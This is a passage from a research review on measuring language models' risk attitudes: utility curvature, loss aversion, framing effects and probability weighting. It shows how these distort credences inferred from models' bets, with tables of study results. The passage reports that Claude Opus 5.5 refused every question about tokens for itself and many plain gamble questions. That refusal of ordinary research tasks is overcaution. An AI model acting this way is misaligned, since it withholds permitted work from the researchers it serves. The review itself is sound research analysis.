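All these estimates assume that a model's choices follow from a single utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices among lotteries maximise expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires the agent to rank any two lotteries, and *transitivity* requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. *Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in preference. *Independence* requires the agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

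Buchanan and Foster tested transitivity by offering three portfolios two at a time. Eleven of the twelve models ranked them consistently in at least 96% of the cases that could reveal a cycle, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%. The models also always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and lower risk. A ranking of portfolios therefore describes their choices well, but describing choices between lotteries with an expected utility function also requires the choices to satisfy the independence axiom.

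The standard test of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The first choice is between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the sure million only if

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0).

The second choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The same inequality applies, so an agent that took the sure million should take the 11% chance. Most people instead take the sure million and then the 10% chance of $5 million (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*). No utility curve fits both choices. If an agent chooses this way, a curve estimated from its choices between lotteries and sure amounts would overstate how cautious it is when choosing between two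 risky options.

Tak and colleagues tested language models on all four axioms in 2026. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that they found widespread violations, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens. These findings are compatible with Buchanan and Foster's high transitivity scores, because Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test did not examine the independence axiom.

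Buchanan and Foster's "independence" scores measure *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a different condition. It requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, clearly worse portfolio is added to the menu. A score of 1 means no change, and scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. Such a shift usually preserves the ranking of clearly different portfolios, but it may move a switching point, where the odds are even. Adding options to a menu of bets can therefore change the price a researcher infers from it.

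Older evidence looks more favourable, but it is limited. Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods, including in a task about risk. Its average consistency score exceeded 0.997 out of a maximum of 1, where a lower score means that the choices contradict each other more severely. But Andrews points out that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. High consistency within one task also doesn't show that the same function would describe choices in another.

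In Buchanan and Foster's four models, reasoning raised choice sensitivity but also strengthened position bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias toward the first option grew from the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of expected return to about 14.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are consistent because they calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Earlier GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning or when one prompt showed all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. But older models departed from expected value mainly because they chose based on details of the story, not because they couldn't calculate. Most of them stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o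 to 93% for GPT-5.6.

An agent that chooses by expected payoff behaves as if its utility were linear, so its lottery choices need no correction for curvature. But calculating an expected payoff requires a probability, and a bet on an event does not state one. A model that estimates the probability and then multiplies it by the payoff may still act as if its utility were linear. If the model instead reacts to the description of the event, its risk-neutral choices on lotteries are little evidence of how it treats the bet.

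### Carrying the estimate to another task or scale

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, make the best case that a risk attitude carries over from one task to another. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, judging the urgency of patients and allocating an investment. In each task, the model or person rated the risk and then chose among actions ranging from cautious to bold. The researchers fitted an ordered logistic regression of choice on rating to 100 trials per model and task, and used the average height of the fitted curve as their measure of boldness.

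Five of the six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) ranked in the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The consistent ranking is weaker evidence because it leaves out Grok 4, but it does suggest that some models are generally bolder than others.

Correcting a bet for risk attitude requires the model's utility curve, so a stable order is not enough. Sun and colleagues' measure relates a model's own risk rating to its action, and it doesn't yield a utility function for points. It also depends on how the model uses the rating scale. If two models act alike, the one that gives higher risk ratings will look bolder.

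Varying the payoff scale is a more direct test. Mikaelson and colleagues offered a lottery with equal chances of paying 50% or 150% of an average amount, and raised that amount from $10 to $10 million. At each level they compared the lottery with 41 sure amounts, asking about each one 50 times. The table shows how far the certainty equivalent fell below the expected value, and the approximate *r* that a power curve would need to produce that discount (*r* is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a logarithm).

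| Model | Discount at $10 | *r* at $10 | Discount at $10 million | *r* at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0 | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.4 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.7 | 24% | 1.9 |

A power curve predicts the same percentage discount at every scale, so no single power curve fits any row. The other common choice in economics, an exponential curve, makes the discount rise too quickly. If the discount were 5% at $10, it would be about 33% at $100. A more flexible function could follow the slow rise, but fitting it would require lotteries at several scales. Holt and Laury found that people also become more risk-averse as real stakes rise, and the models may be imitating them. Mikaelson and colleagues consider both this explanation and caution learned in later training, but their data can't distinguish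 between them.

The curves fitted at high stakes don't work for a simple ticket that pays either a prize or nothing. When *r* is 1 or more, the utility of receiving nothing is minus infinity. The curve for Opus 5 at $10 million therefore predicts that the model would pay nothing for any ticket that could lose, however likely the ticket is to win.

For some models, the certainty equivalent also depended on who received the payoff. In the token gambles, Kimi K3's was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. GLM-5.2's were 9.50 and 8.34, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases. The next table uses the results for Opus 5 to show how such differences could change an inferred credence. Each row gives the credence inferred from a price of 36 for an event ticket that pays 100 points, using a power curve estimated from one kind of lottery. The calculation assumes that the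 token gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, as in the stability test.

| Lottery used to estimate the curve | Certainty equivalent | Power *a* | Inferred credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for another AI | 9.48 tokens | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Tokens for itself | 9.10 tokens | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Tokens for a person | 7.98 tokens | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Equal chances of $5 and $15 | about $9.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Depending on the calibration, the same price would imply that the model thinks the event is unlikely or that it thinks the event is slightly more likely than not. All four rows come from one model in one study, so differences between laboratories or model versions do not contribute to the spread.

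Opus 5's risk aversion is hard to measure. Its certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts, while those of the three other frontier models in that test did not change. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures show the reverse. Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen realistic stories. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, only the investment story noticeably changed behaviour compared with the same numbers presented without a story. An estimate from plain lotteries is therefore a better guide to the behaviour of these three models than to that of Opus 5, at least at similar stakes.

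The procedure failed for Claude Opus 5.5, which refused every question about tokens for itself and up to a third of the questions in some sets of plain gambles. In one story about its autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Fitting a curve to only the questions it answered would be risky, because those answers may not be typical.

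A researcher who wants to correct an event bet should therefore estimate the curve on lotteries with the same prizes, recipient, story and reasoning setting as the bet, and with several stated probabilities. The researcher should leave some lotteries out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts their prices. If the predictions are off by ten points in a hundred, there is little reason to expect a smaller error on the event bet, which has no stated probability to check the answer against.

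## How losses and wording change the odds a model accepts

The gambles used to estimate utility curves in the previous section offered only gains, but in many bets the model can also lose points. In Smolin and Wilder's bets, for example, the model lost a point whenever the event did not occur. A curve fitted to gains doesn't show how the model treats that loss. People often weigh losses more heavily than gains, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so researchers need to check whether models do the same.

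Whether an outcome counts as a loss depends on the *reference point*, the position from which an agent measures gains and losses. Suppose a model holds one point and can exchange it for a ticket that pays three points if E occurs. If the reference point is zero, the model is choosing between a sure gain of one point and a chance to gain three, and neither option can produce a loss. The same exchange risks a loss of one point for a chance to gain two if the reference point is the model's current balance, even though the possible final balances are identical.

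The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the reference point into *prospect theory*, which they published in 1979. A common form of its value function is

v(*x*) = *x*^α for a gain of *x*, and v(−*x*) = −λ*x*^α for a loss of *x*.

The factor λ measures loss aversion. When λ is above 1, a loss outweighs an equal gain. When α is below 1, each further point gained or lost matters less. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a λ of 2.25 and an α of 0.88 for people. The full theory also includes probability weighting, which the calculations below leave out.

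With α at 0.88, a sure gain of 5 points has a value of 4.12 and an even chance of 10 points has a value of 3.79, so the agent takes the sure gain. If the same amounts are losses, the order reverses and the agent gambles. The loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies the values of both losses equally, so it doesn't change this choice. The tendency to gamble when facing only losses therefore comes from the curvature set by α, and loss aversion affects only choices that mix gains with losses.

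*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with a prompt that described it as having just won or just lost a $5 bet, and offered it a second $5 bet before anyone paid. At even odds, GPT-4 accepted in 3 of 10 replies as the winner and in all 10 as the loser. Both roles faced the same gamble if gains and losses are measured from after the first bet. The difference makes sense if they are measured from before it, because the winner then had a gain to protect and the loser had a chance to get back to zero. When the odds of the second bet were 80 to 20 in the winner's favour, the winner always accepted and the loser never did. Ten replies per role from an obsolete model are weak evidence, but they suggest that a running score in a prompt could affect whether a model accepts the next bet.

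### The credence needed to accept a bet

Let a bet win *r* points if E occurs and lose one point otherwise. An agent with credence *p*, a loss-aversion factor of λ and no curvature gives the bet a value of *pr* − λ(1 − *p*). Refusing has a value of 0, so the agent accepts only if *pr* is greater than λ(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > λ / (*r* + λ).

When *r* is 2, the threshold is 33% without loss aversion, 39% if λ is 1.28 and 53% if λ is 2.25. An observer who ignores loss aversion will take every refusal to mean that the agent's credence is below 33%. If the agent's λ is 2.25 and its credence is 50%, it will refuse, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it considers E unlikely.

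Suppose the observer instead raises *r* until the agent accepts, which happens when *r* reaches λ(1 − *p*)/*p*. The observer then infers a credence of 1/(1 + *r*), which equals *p*/(*p* + λ(1 − *p*)). The table shows the inferred credence for three true credences.

| λ | Threshold at 2:1 | Inferred when the truth is 0.2 | Inferred when the truth is 0.6 | Inferred when the truth is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
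| 1 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1.28 | 39% | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 2.25 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If an observer ignores a model's loss aversion, the odds they infer are the model's true odds divided by λ. The inferred credence is off by at most about 0.06 when λ is 1.28, and by at most 0.2 when λ is 2.25. For unlikely events, loss aversion distorts the inferred credence less than strong curvature does. With a λ of 2.25, the observer would infer 0.023 from a true credence of 0.05, whereas an observer who ignored square-root utility in the ticket example would infer 0.0025.

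Under this formula, loss aversion alone would make a model with a credence of 0.6 refuse Smolin and Wilder's 2:1 bet only if λ were at least 3, which is higher than the usual estimate for people.

As with curvature, bets on not-E can help reveal loss aversion if the agent's credences in E and not-E sum to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.6 in E and a λ of 2.25 accepts bets on E once *r* reaches 1.5 and bets on not-E once *r* reaches 3.375. The product of these two thresholds is 5.06, which is λ squared, whereas it would be 1 without loss aversion. This check also assumes that value is linear.

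### Estimates for nine models

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models 50/50 gambles with stakes of £0.20 to £12. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and older ones such as GPT-4o mini. Each model completed 30 runs of 90 choices. Each choice had its own prompt, and the gamble was listed first half the time. In a third of the choices, the model chose between a gamble that could win or lose money and a guaranteed £0. The rest involved only gains or only losses.

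The estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and seven of the nine fell between 1.03 and 1.19. The lowest and highest came from models whose choices corresponded poorly to the payoffs. GPT-4o mini, at 0.88, gambled 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick, at 1.59, gambled only 32% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and no utility function that Marks and Vollberg tried fitted its choices well. The other seven estimates are better evidence, and they are far below 2.25 and also below the average of about 1.96 that Brown and colleagues found in a 2024 meta-analysis of studies on people.

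Kimi K2.5's λ also varied with how the gambles were presented in the prompt. A slightly different fit gave a λ of 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included the model's earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the gambles appeared in a single list. For GPT-5 nano, λ never exceeded 1.04. Marks and Vollberg compared these formats on only two models, so the size of the effect in others is unknown.

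When the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, eight of the models gambled only 11% to 38% of the time, and GPT-4o mini gambled 57% of the time. A tiny preference is enough to settle a tie, so the low rates don't necessarily reflect substantial caution. In a second task, about buying stocks before a news announcement, GPT-5 nano bought every time the expected gain was positive and never when the possible gain and loss were equal. Any λ slightly above 1 would produce that pattern. With a λ of 1.01, the model would refuse every even-money bet on a fair coin, but its probability threshold for accepting a 2:1 bet would rise by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

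To turn a published λ into a threshold, readers also need the curvature, α, from the same fit. If value is curved, the condition for accepting a bet that risks one unit to win *r* becomes *p* > λ/(*r*^α + λ). For Kimi K2.5 with separate prompts, the fit to gambles that mixed gains and losses gave a λ of 1.05 and an α of about 0.39. Its threshold for a bet that wins £2 or loses £1 would be 34% using λ alone, but 44% using both parameters. Both figures are extrapolations, because every gamble in the study had even chances.

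### Ratings of gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings were highly asymmetric, and eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 near the maximum but losses of the same size at only about half the negative maximum. Llama 3.1 70B rated small losses more intensely than small gains and did the reverse for larger amounts.

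Ratings like these are a poor substitute for choices. Using Gemini's ratio of about 0.51 as its λ would give a predicted threshold of 20% for a 2:1 bet, whereas the λ of 1.04 from its choices gives 34%, before any correction for curvature.

This doesn't prove that models use one set of values for feelings and another for decisions, because the models rated outcomes one at a time, whereas a choice always involves comparing at least two. When GPT-5 nano rated all the outcomes in one list, its ratings became almost perfectly linear and symmetric. Kimi K2.5's ratings also became much more linear, with slightly more weight on losses. Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models construct their valuations when asked, so a researcher should measure λ with prompts that closely resemble the bets.

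### Stories with equal expected values

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, reported that prospect theory often predicts how language models take risks. He gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 stories about business, sport and international crises. Each story offered a choice of a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, all with the same expected value. One version of each story described the points as gains, and the other as losses prevented.

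Payne looked for *framing effects*, which are changes in choice caused by describing the options differently while keeping the payoffs the same. The table shows how often the models chose the sure option, with results for all five combined.

| Story | Described as gains | Described as losses |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
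| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

The first four rows fit prospect theory, since the models took more risks to avoid losses. The effect was strong but reversed in the career story, and small in the business and trade stories. No single value function can produce all seven rows, so a correction estimated on one topic could make the inferred credence less accurate on another.

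These results conflict with Marks and Vollberg's less than they appear to. Payne measured whether models gamble more when they face losses, which depends on α in the value function, while Marks and Vollberg's low estimates are of λ, the loss-aversion parameter. Prospect theory also best fit the choices of eight of Marks and Vollberg's nine models. A model can therefore follow parts of the theory with almost no loss aversion.

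The tasks also differ. Payne's options always had equal expected value, so a slight preference could decide every choice, and the percentages don't show how many points a model would give up for the option it preferred. Marks and Vollberg varied the gain and the loss, which let them estimate that trade-off. They also used plain sums of money instead of stories.

Newer models may respond less to stories. Mikaelson and colleagues found this trend across successive GPT models, and Payne's models are mostly older than Marks and Vollberg's. But age alone doesn't produce loss aversion, because GPT-4o mini is one of the oldest models in the later study and had the lowest λ. Neither study ran the other's task, so we can't say how much each difference contributed. The ties and the stories seem the most likely causes, since they could produce large shifts even in a model with a λ of 1.

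Payne's strongest evidence that the wording mattered comes from a version of the problem written in mathematical notation. He tested only GPT-4o and o3 on this version, and every response expressed indifference between the options, whether the problem involved gains or losses. When he required the models to choose, the framing effect still did not appear.

However, besides removing the story, the notation may have specified the utility function. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, o3 starts from the premise that the value function is linear and concludes that the decision maker is risk-neutral. If the problem did specify the function, indifference was the correct answer to a calculation, and it is little evidence of how the models value points when they are free to choose.

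### A gift recast as a currency trade

Some wording effects occur without any lottery. In the *dictator game*, one player decides how much of a pot of money to share with another. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this game to ten open-weight models. The first player kept the whole pot if the second rejected the offer, so the first player made the most money by offering nothing. Most of the models offered close to half.

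Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, and if the buyer refused, the trader would sell at the full market price. The trader's payoffs had the same structure as before, but offers moved towards zero, and those of the two Llama 4 models fell to zero.

The model's role in the story also had a large effect. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised the first player, but offered about 45% when it was the first player.

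Cook and colleagues think the new wording worked partly because it led models to draw less on the academic literature about such games. Its effect may therefore not come entirely from a stronger preference for fairness towards a person than towards an institutional buyer. Phi 4, for example, justified an offer of 40% by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known *ultimatum game*, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. But in the game Phi 4 was playing, the first player does best when the offer is rejected. Fitting a utility function to Phi 4's offers would make this apparent mistake about the rules look like a concern for equality.

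### What a change of wording can alter

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.45 in E and accepts a bet that wins two points or loses one. A researcher rewrites the prompt, and the model refuses. Several changes could explain this:

- The new wording increases the weight of the loss, and λ rises above 1.64.
- The model now treats E as less likely, and the probability it uses falls below one third.
- The new story adds a cost to losing, such as embarrassment, that is worth more than 0.64 points.

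The refusal looks the same under each explanation. Only the second involves the probability, and even then the model may have changed its credence or given the same credence less weight in the decision.

Payne's championship story probably changed the situation. The game is tied in the version about gains, but the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the version about losses. GPT-4o chose the riskiest option because it reasoned that preventing half a point was unlikely to change the result. An agent that cares about winning the game could choose the same option for that reason, so GPT-4o's choice need not reflect a special attitude to losses.

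A model can also add its own consequences to a story and weigh them alongside the listed points. In one of the military stories, o3 calculated that all three options had equal expected values, then decided based on deterrence, casualties and allies' reactions. Payne found that o3 calculated the expected value in about 85% of its military decisions, so a failure to do the arithmetic can't explain its framing effects there.

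To narrow down the cause, researchers can keep the story, the balance and the recipient fixed, and change only whether the prompt describes an outcome as losing a point or as failing to receive one. They can also replace the event with a stated probability in both versions. If the switching odds still move by the same amount, a change in credence probably isn't the cause. Asking the model how many points it would have after each outcome can catch mistakes like Phi 4's, although a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model used it when choosing.

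### Bets without losses

The simplest way to keep λ out of an inferred credence is to use only outcomes of zero or more. A choice between the 100-point ticket and a sure amount does this, as long as the model measures both from zero. If the model has a credence of 0.6 and values points linearly, it switches to the sure amount at 60 points, whatever its λ.

Asking the model to *buy* the same ticket can reintroduce a possible loss. At a price of 40 points, the model gains 60 if E occurs and loses 40 if it doesn't. With a λ of 2.25 and a credence of 0.6, the weighted gain and loss balance, so the model will pay at most 40 points, and the observer infers a credence of 0.4 rather than 0.6. Prompts should therefore offer a choice between the ticket and the sure amount, and avoid giving the model points and then asking it to stake them.

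A researcher can remove the losses from a bet by adding the size of the possible loss to every outcome, including the outcome of declining. A bet that wins two points if E occurs and loses one otherwise becomes a choice between one sure point and a ticket that pays three points if E occurs and nothing otherwise. This removes the effect of loss aversion but not of curvature in the value function. For an agent with the classic human parameters, the threshold probability of E is 55% in the original bet and 38% in the converted one. For an agent with linear value and no loss aversion, it is 33% in both.

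Offering a choice between two tickets with the same prize, one that wins if the event happens and one with a stated chance of winning, also avoids losses. Bets in which every outcome is a loss are less useful. Marks and Vollberg point out that λ cannot be separated from choice sensitivity in such bets, and an agent with an α below 1 will tend to gamble in them.

Earlier answers left in the prompt can distort a model's choices even when a bet involves no losses. Kimi K2.5 chose the gamble with the higher expected value 94% of the time with separate prompts, but 74% of the time when the prompt included its previous ratings and choices. The longer prompt may have caused part of the drop, but using a new conversation for each question avoids both the earlier answers and the added length.

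A researcher can check whether the conversion worked by running the original and converted bets on lotteries with stated probabilities. If the two versions still have different thresholds after a correction for curvature, the model is probably responding to losses in the original, and the converted version is safer to use for the event.

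## Telling probability weighting apart from mistaken belief

The corrections for curvature and losses assume that a model that reads "10%" in a prompt acts as if the chance were 10%. An agent that weights probabilities knows that the chance is 10% but chooses as if it were some other number. The *weighting function* w(*p*) gives that number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a widely used form in 1992:

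w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, w(*p*) equals *p*, so there is no weighting. When γ is below 1, the agent overweights small chances and underweights large ones. When γ is above 1, the agent underweights small chances. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.61 for people choosing between gains. At that value, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, a 10% chance 0.186, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 90% chance 0.71.

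Suppose a ticket gives 100 points if E occurs, and an agent with linear utility values it at 18.6 points. The agent may have a credence of 0.186 in E and no probability weighting, or a credence of 0.10 and a γ of 0.61. No choice between this ticket and a sure amount can separate the two explanations. The agent would value a ticket on not-E at 81 points under the first explanation and 71 under the second. But incoherent credences could also produce the lower value, just as they could when the rival explanation was utility curvature.

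### Whether the model took in the number

Stating the probability in the prompt helps separate probability weighting from mistaken belief, but a language model may still hold a different credence. If the prompt gives the ticket a 10% chance and the model pays 18.6 points, it may be weighting the probability, or it may have a credence of 0.186 because it overlooked the stated number or confused it with another one. The model may also doubt the number if the lottery has a story around it, for instance if the prompt gives a new restaurant a 95% chance of success. It has less reason to doubt a stated probability for a plain draw from an urn.

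Three checks help:

- **Repeating the probability.** The researcher asks the model what the chance of winning is. A wrong answer points to a mistaken belief, although a right answer shows only that the model can find the number.
- **Computing the expected value.** The model should answer that a 10% chance of 100 points is worth 10 points on average. This question belongs in a separate conversation, because a model that has just worked out the answer may use it as its price.
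- **Choosing between chances of the same prize.** An agent that overweights 10% also gives 12% a higher weight than 10%, so it still prefers a 12% chance of 100 points to a 10% chance. A model that often picks the 10% chance is misreading the options or choosing carelessly.

The same-prize check can also compare two descriptions of one chance, such as "10%" and "10 winning balls out of 100". An agent that understands both descriptions should value the two bets equally, whatever its utility or weighting. If a model passes all these checks and still pays 18.6 points, weighting becomes a plausible explanation.

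In people, probability weighting may not be fully distinct from misperception. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) explains human weighting by how the mind encodes and then decodes probabilities. On that account, a person who acts as if 10% were 18.6% has in a sense misperceived the number, even if they can repeat it correctly.

### From stated chances to events

A bet on an event has no stated probability to weight. In 1998, Craig Fox and Tversky proposed a *two-stage account*, in which a person first judges how likely the event is and then weights that judgement as they would weight a stated chance. If *c* is the credence and 0 points have a utility of 0, the ticket's value is w(*c*) × u(100). In 2004, the economist Peter Wakker showed how to divide decision weights into a belief part and a risk-attitude part from choices alone.

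If the two-stage account holds, a researcher can fit w to lotteries with stated probabilities and then run it backwards:

1. Divide the utility of the ticket's price by the utility of the prize. With straight-line utility and a price of 18.6, this gives 0.186.
2. Find the probability that has this weight. With a γ of 0.61, it is 0.10, which is the inferred credence.

The utility curve matters as much as γ does. With square-root utility, step 1 gives 0.43 and the inferred credence is 0.52.

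The weighting function has no simple inverse formula, so a computer has to search for the probability that produces a given weight, and there may be more than one. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that the curve is sure to rise throughout only if γ is above 0.279. At a γ of 0.2, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.075 and a 50% chance only 0.054, which cannot sensibly describe an agent that prefers better odds.

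Tickets that offer a prize or nothing can't separate probability weighting from utility curvature unless the researcher assumes a formula for each. An agent with square-root utility and no weighting values a ticket with probability *p* of winning 100 points at 100*p*² points, and so does an agent with linear utility that weights *p* as *p*². The researcher needs lotteries with two prizes above zero to separate the two without assuming formulas. But correcting the credence inferred from an event ticket of the same form doesn't require separating them. If the agent gives a 10% ticket and the event ticket the same price, the two-stage account implies a credence of 0.10, whether weighting or curvature explains that price.

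### When events have weights of their own

The inversion fails if the agent treats an event differently from a stated chance that it considers equally likely. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and a second holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays 100 euros. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) reports that about 60% of people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on, and cites a review of 39 studies in which the median was 59%.

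No pair of credences that sum to 1 explains this preference under expected utility. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on black would need a credence below 0.5 that the unknown urn yields black, and if they also prefer the known urn when betting on white, they would need a credence below 0.5 for white too. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes Einhorn and Hogarth (1985) as saying that most people have no favourite colour when they bet on the unknown urn alone. They seem to give each colour a chance of one half and still dislike betting on that urn. This preference for known over unknown chances is called *ambiguity aversion*.

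Suppose an agent has a γ of 0.61 and pays 42 points for a ticket with a stated 50% chance of 100 points. For a ticket on the unknown urn it pays 35, whether the winning colour is black or white. The inversion turns 35 into a credence of 0.36 in each colour, although the agent's actual credence in each is 0.5. Pricing both sides of every event bet reveals the shortfall, since the two inferred credences sum to only 0.72, but incoherent credences are again a possible cause.

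Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, ran a similar test on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. A typical prompt offered $30 for drawing a red ball and a choice of two urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most of the models chose the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. An instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 7B seemed neutral between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

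This suggests ambiguity aversion, but the test as described has two gaps. It offered bets only on red, so a model that thought red slightly less likely than black in the unknown urn would also choose the known one. Adding the same bets on black would rule that out. The two options were also equally good for an agent with a credence of one half in red, so the choice rate doesn't show how strong the preference is. Lowering the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switches would measure that strength.

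Even a preference for the known urn whichever colour wins has more than one explanation. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) describes an experiment in which people made the Ellsberg-style choice just as often as in earlier Ellsberg experiments, even though the classical models of ambiguity aversion rule it out in this design. A language model may also be repeating a famous textbook answer, which is less likely if the task is unfamiliar.

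*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses an experiment in which people divide a budget among three possible states. In one version they know that each state has a probability of one third, and in the other they know this only of the second state. Nothing else differs, so the comparison isolates the effect of not knowing the other two probabilities. The paper analyses each person separately because attitudes to ambiguity vary widely, and pooling several language models would be risky for the same reason.

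### Weighting curves fitted to language models

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross and colleagues found no probability weighting in GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo for gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo's weighting curve was more distorted than the human one. But the model was less reliable with losses and sometimes made choices that contradicted its stated strategy, so errors may account for part of the distortion.

Later estimates of γ vary widely. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and found values from 0.58 to 3.65. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found values between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of seven frontier models and 2.17 for GPT-4.1.

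The next table shows why the spread matters. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 rows use fits by Ge and colleagues, and the other rows use fits by Wang and colleagues. The last two columns give the credence each fit would imply if the model paid 18.6 points for a 100-point event ticket. One column assumes straight-line utility, and the other uses the power curve from the same fit.

| Model | γ | Weight of 10% | Weight of 50% | Credence from γ alone | Credence from γ and curvature |
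|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.007 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.89 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.65 | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.1's γ of 0.81 looks much like the human value of 0.79 in the same study, yet the frontier reasoning models in that study, including GPT-5.1, chose almost like agents that maximise expected payoff. The small number of lotteries explains how both can be true. Ge and colleagues used three pairs, each in a gain and a loss version:

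- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

In the gain versions, an agent that maximises expected payoff takes the first option in the first two pairs and the second option in the last. So do agents with the values fitted to GPT-5.1 (a γ of 0.81 and a utility power of 0.87) and to Olmo 3 32B Think (1.16 and 1.33). The lotteries therefore barely distinguish mild overweighting of small chances from mild underweighting, or either from no weighting. In GPT-5.1's row of the table, the two fitted parameters offset each other, so using both brings the credence back to 0.19. Using γ alone would introduce an error where there was none.

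The human estimate of γ is no more reliable. It fell from 0.79 to 0.13 when Ge and colleagues used a single choice sensitivity and a loss-aversion factor instead of separate sensitivities for gains and losses. The two versions fitted about equally well, although at a γ of 0.13 the weighting curve does not rise over the whole range of probabilities. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

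They also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-4.1's γ fell from 2.17 to 0.74, while those of the three frontier reasoning models rose to about 1. With these lists, a model may again be mistaken about the probabilities. A gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 12% chance of producing no wins in 20 draws, and a model that sees such a list has good reason to estimate less than 10%. If γ is fitted using the true 10%, that reasonable estimate will look like underweighting.

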